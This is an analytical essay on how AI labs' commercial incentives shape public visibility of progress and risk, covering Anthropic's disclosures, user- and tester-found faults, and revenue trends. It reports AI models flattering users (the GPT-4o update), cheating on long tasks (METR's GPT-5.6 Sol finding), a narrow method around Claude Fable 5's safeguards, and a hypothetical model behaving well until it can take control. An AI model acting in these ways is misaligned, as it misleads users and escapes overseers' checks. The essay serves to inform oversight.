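Anthropic's earlier public statements gave a weaker impression of the speedup from AI. In August, it reported publicly that the speedup was significant but had not reached a factor of two. In a confidential version of that report, Anthropic put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models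 Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the November 2 amendment to its stock-market listing filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reports. The first version, filed a week earlier, did not include this wording. The definition requires progress to reach, or be on course for, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings, published three days after the amendment, show that Anthropic had already met the definition.

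This is a real gain in visibility, and product revenue helped bring it about, since Anthropic's sales record made such a large listing possible. Legal liability to investors also gives a company a reason to keep such warnings up to date. But the filing included no measurements that would let a reader test its warning. Investors also mainly need to know about dangers to the company, which are not always the same as dangers to the public. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so it doesn't have to publish such a warning.

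### Faults found by users and by testers

Rare faults are more likely to show up in wide use than in testing. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10 million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching the failure. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, they will see it about ten times a day.

It can also reveal common faults that testers underestimate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later wrote that its standard tests and a small trial with users had produced good results, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

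The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a more disputed case. Company, private and government testers had spent thousands of hours on it without finding a universal way around its safeguards. After the release, someone found a narrower method, and the US government took the model offline. Towards AI's *TAI #209* reports Anthropic's view that the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a workaround. WIRED reported that the National Security Agency took the problem more seriously and judged that some of the safeguards could be removed. The release exposed a weakness that testing had missed, but it is unclear how dangerous that weakness was.

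Testers have found other things that customers probably wouldn't. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on June 26, 2026, 13 days before OpenAI released the model. A customer who asks for a working program and gets one may never learn how the model produced it, but METR's reviewers read through suspicious runs. They judged that at least 16% of various models' apparent successes on METR's longest tasks were illegitimate. OpenAI's own tests also led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it.

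Testers can also switch off safeguards. OpenAI did this to measure GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, which the safeguards should prevent ordinary customers from seeing at all.

Testing models on real work can also show that they are less capable than their scores imply. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Such tests are more useful for judging economic effects than danger, because a model that is bad at writing research reports can still be very good at breaking into computers.

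Evidence of actual harm may come too late or be too coarse. Epoch's polls found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents between June and September 2026, after Fable 5 came out. This is evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but the polls provide little information about attacks on companies or the risk of a rare disaster. Wide use is best at exposing faults that appear often, do limited harm and are easy to recognize. If a model behaved well until it had a chance to take control, it could be in commercial use for years without anyone detecting the danger.

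### How much of the pattern sales explain

Scaling can produce a smooth trend regardless of who pays for it. Before ChatGPT, researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as it is trained with more computing power. A government that increased training compute by a constant factor each year might get similar gradual improvement without selling anything, so the smooth trend is weak evidence that products influenced it.

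The timing of the two clearest breaks doesn't suggest that sales caused them either. The first came with reasoning models in September 2024, when labs found a better method. The second began at Anthropic around October 2025, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Revenue could still have contributed by paying for the chips that run Anthropic's research agents.

Revenue growth sped up without an obvious effect on the broader capability trend. Leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The Epoch index kept rising at about 14 points a year until summer 2026. Chips take years to order and install, so a delayed effect is possible, and the November scores might be the start of one.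 The labs may also have needed all the extra money just to stay on the trend, since each further gain has required much more computing power than the last.

Products probably have their largest effect on how often the public sees a new model. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, but between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set new records, one every 53 days on average. The top score rose 14 points a year, so each of these models typically had to add only about 2 points. If the labs had together released only one model a year, the same research would have reached the public in 14-point steps.

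Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, had not released a model two years after its founding, as one would expect if sales drive releases. But DeepSeek published its models while funded mainly by a hedge fund, so reputation or a belief in openness can also lead a lab to release its models.

The commercial pressure to release models could weaken as AI takes over more research. Withholding a model is expensive as long as it is worth more to customers than to the lab's own researchers. But if using it internally for four months produced a much better successor, a lab with enough cash might prefer to wait, and the public would lose sight of AI progress just as it sped up.
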